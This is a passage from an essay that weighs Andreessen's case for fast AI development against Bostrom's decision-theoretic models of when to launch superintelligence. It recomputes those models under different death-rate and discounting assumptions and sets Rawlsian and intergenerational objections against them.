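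The separateness of persons does not rule out every policy that harms somebody. A few people will eventually die on any new road, and a society that refused to risk a single life could build nothing. Such risks are easier to justify when the people who bear them also share the benefits, as most road users do. Andreessen's main defence of AI can be put in these terms.

### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen, quoted in QOSHE, says that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "serves us". He expects AI to save lives, so he calls slowing it murder.

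The word "murder" is hard to defend. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* observes that Andreessen does not apply it to deaths that result from too little oversight. The word would also apply to far more than regulation. A few thousand dollars' worth of malaria nets saves about one life, so anyone who spent that money on a luxury would also be a murderer, including the owner of the three Malibu mansions that White mentions. Mother Jones adds that countries already know how to prevent many deaths of young children and mothers, but politicians often fail to pay for it.

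The argument is still serious without the word. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough. Andreessen counts the lives lost to delay but not the lives that delay might save by reducing this risk.

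Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, so it was surprising that he later made the most careful case for developing it quickly. He considers only what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but the disease will do so if left untreated, so a surgeon who considers only the danger of operating is giving bad advice.

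His simplest model supposes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, they could expect about 1,400 years, because they would die as rarely as healthy 20-year-olds do now. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it at once raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

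Bostrom mentions in a footnote that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. By the same formula, it would then be better to kill 96 people in every hundred and give the other four 1,400 years each, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Rawls's objection applies directly to this case. The original gamble is less unfair because everybody faces the same danger, but a few companies and governments would be choosing for everyone, whereas a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise at a 97 per cent risk, not that the risk would be acceptable, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

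### How long to wait

The more useful question is how long to work on safety before launching. In Bostrom's next model, the best waiting time in years is:

*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, waiting does not help. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* is 0.105. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40 and *n* at 1/1,400, which gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk would be about 19 per cent, and another year of research would no longer save more lives than would be lost during the delay. In this model, launching at that point would be best for people alive today, despite the remaining risk of extinction.

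That result depends heavily on the death rate. An average of 40 remaining years implies a yearly rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, only if people are equally likely to die at every age. About 0.75 per cent of people actually die each year, because most are not old. Bostrom's figure therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of more than three. With 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of about 20 years and a risk at launch of about 6 per cent. A full calculation would give a somewhat shorter wait, since people alive today will die at a faster rate as they grow older.

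Bostrom varies other assumptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the table gives figures from that paper. Every row starts from a risk of 50 per cent and keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
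| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The recommended waits are fairly similar when safety research makes good progress, but they range from none to nearly three decades when it makes little. An argument for haste may therefore depend on how much a person should care about her life in a hundred years' time, which is debatable. The size of the danger matters even more. If the initial risk is only 5 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, launching immediately is best in all four versions. Andreessen and his opponents therefore disagree largely about *p*, which this kind of calculation cannot supply.

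Bostrom also suggests moving quickly until a system is nearly ready, when researchers would learn most from studying it, and then pausing briefly before the full launch. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful groups or require oppressive enforcement. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65.

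How much people stand to gain from faster development depends partly on their age. In a rich country, an 85-year-old has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about one in ten thousand. If a year's delay cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, it would be bad for the 85-year-old, who might not live to see the cure, but very good for the child. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would strengthen the case for speed. Someone who sided with Rawls would ask what the child gets in return for the greater risk.

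The answer changes again if future generations count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can then be worth it for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more. The case for haste is thus strongest for someone who cares only about people alive today, the same people critics accuse accelerationists of neglecting.

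Andreessen can use this argument, but it fits Verdon's view poorly. Verdon wants intelligence to spread through the universe over immense spans of time. Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, so he should be willing to wait a decade for even a tiny improvement in the odds. He would have reason to hurry if he thought a machine that killed everyone would be just as good a successor as one that did not, but then his critics would be right about him. He could also fear that a pause would become a permanent ban, which Bostrom lists among the dangers. That fear is reasonable, but a pause with a fixed end date would partly address it.
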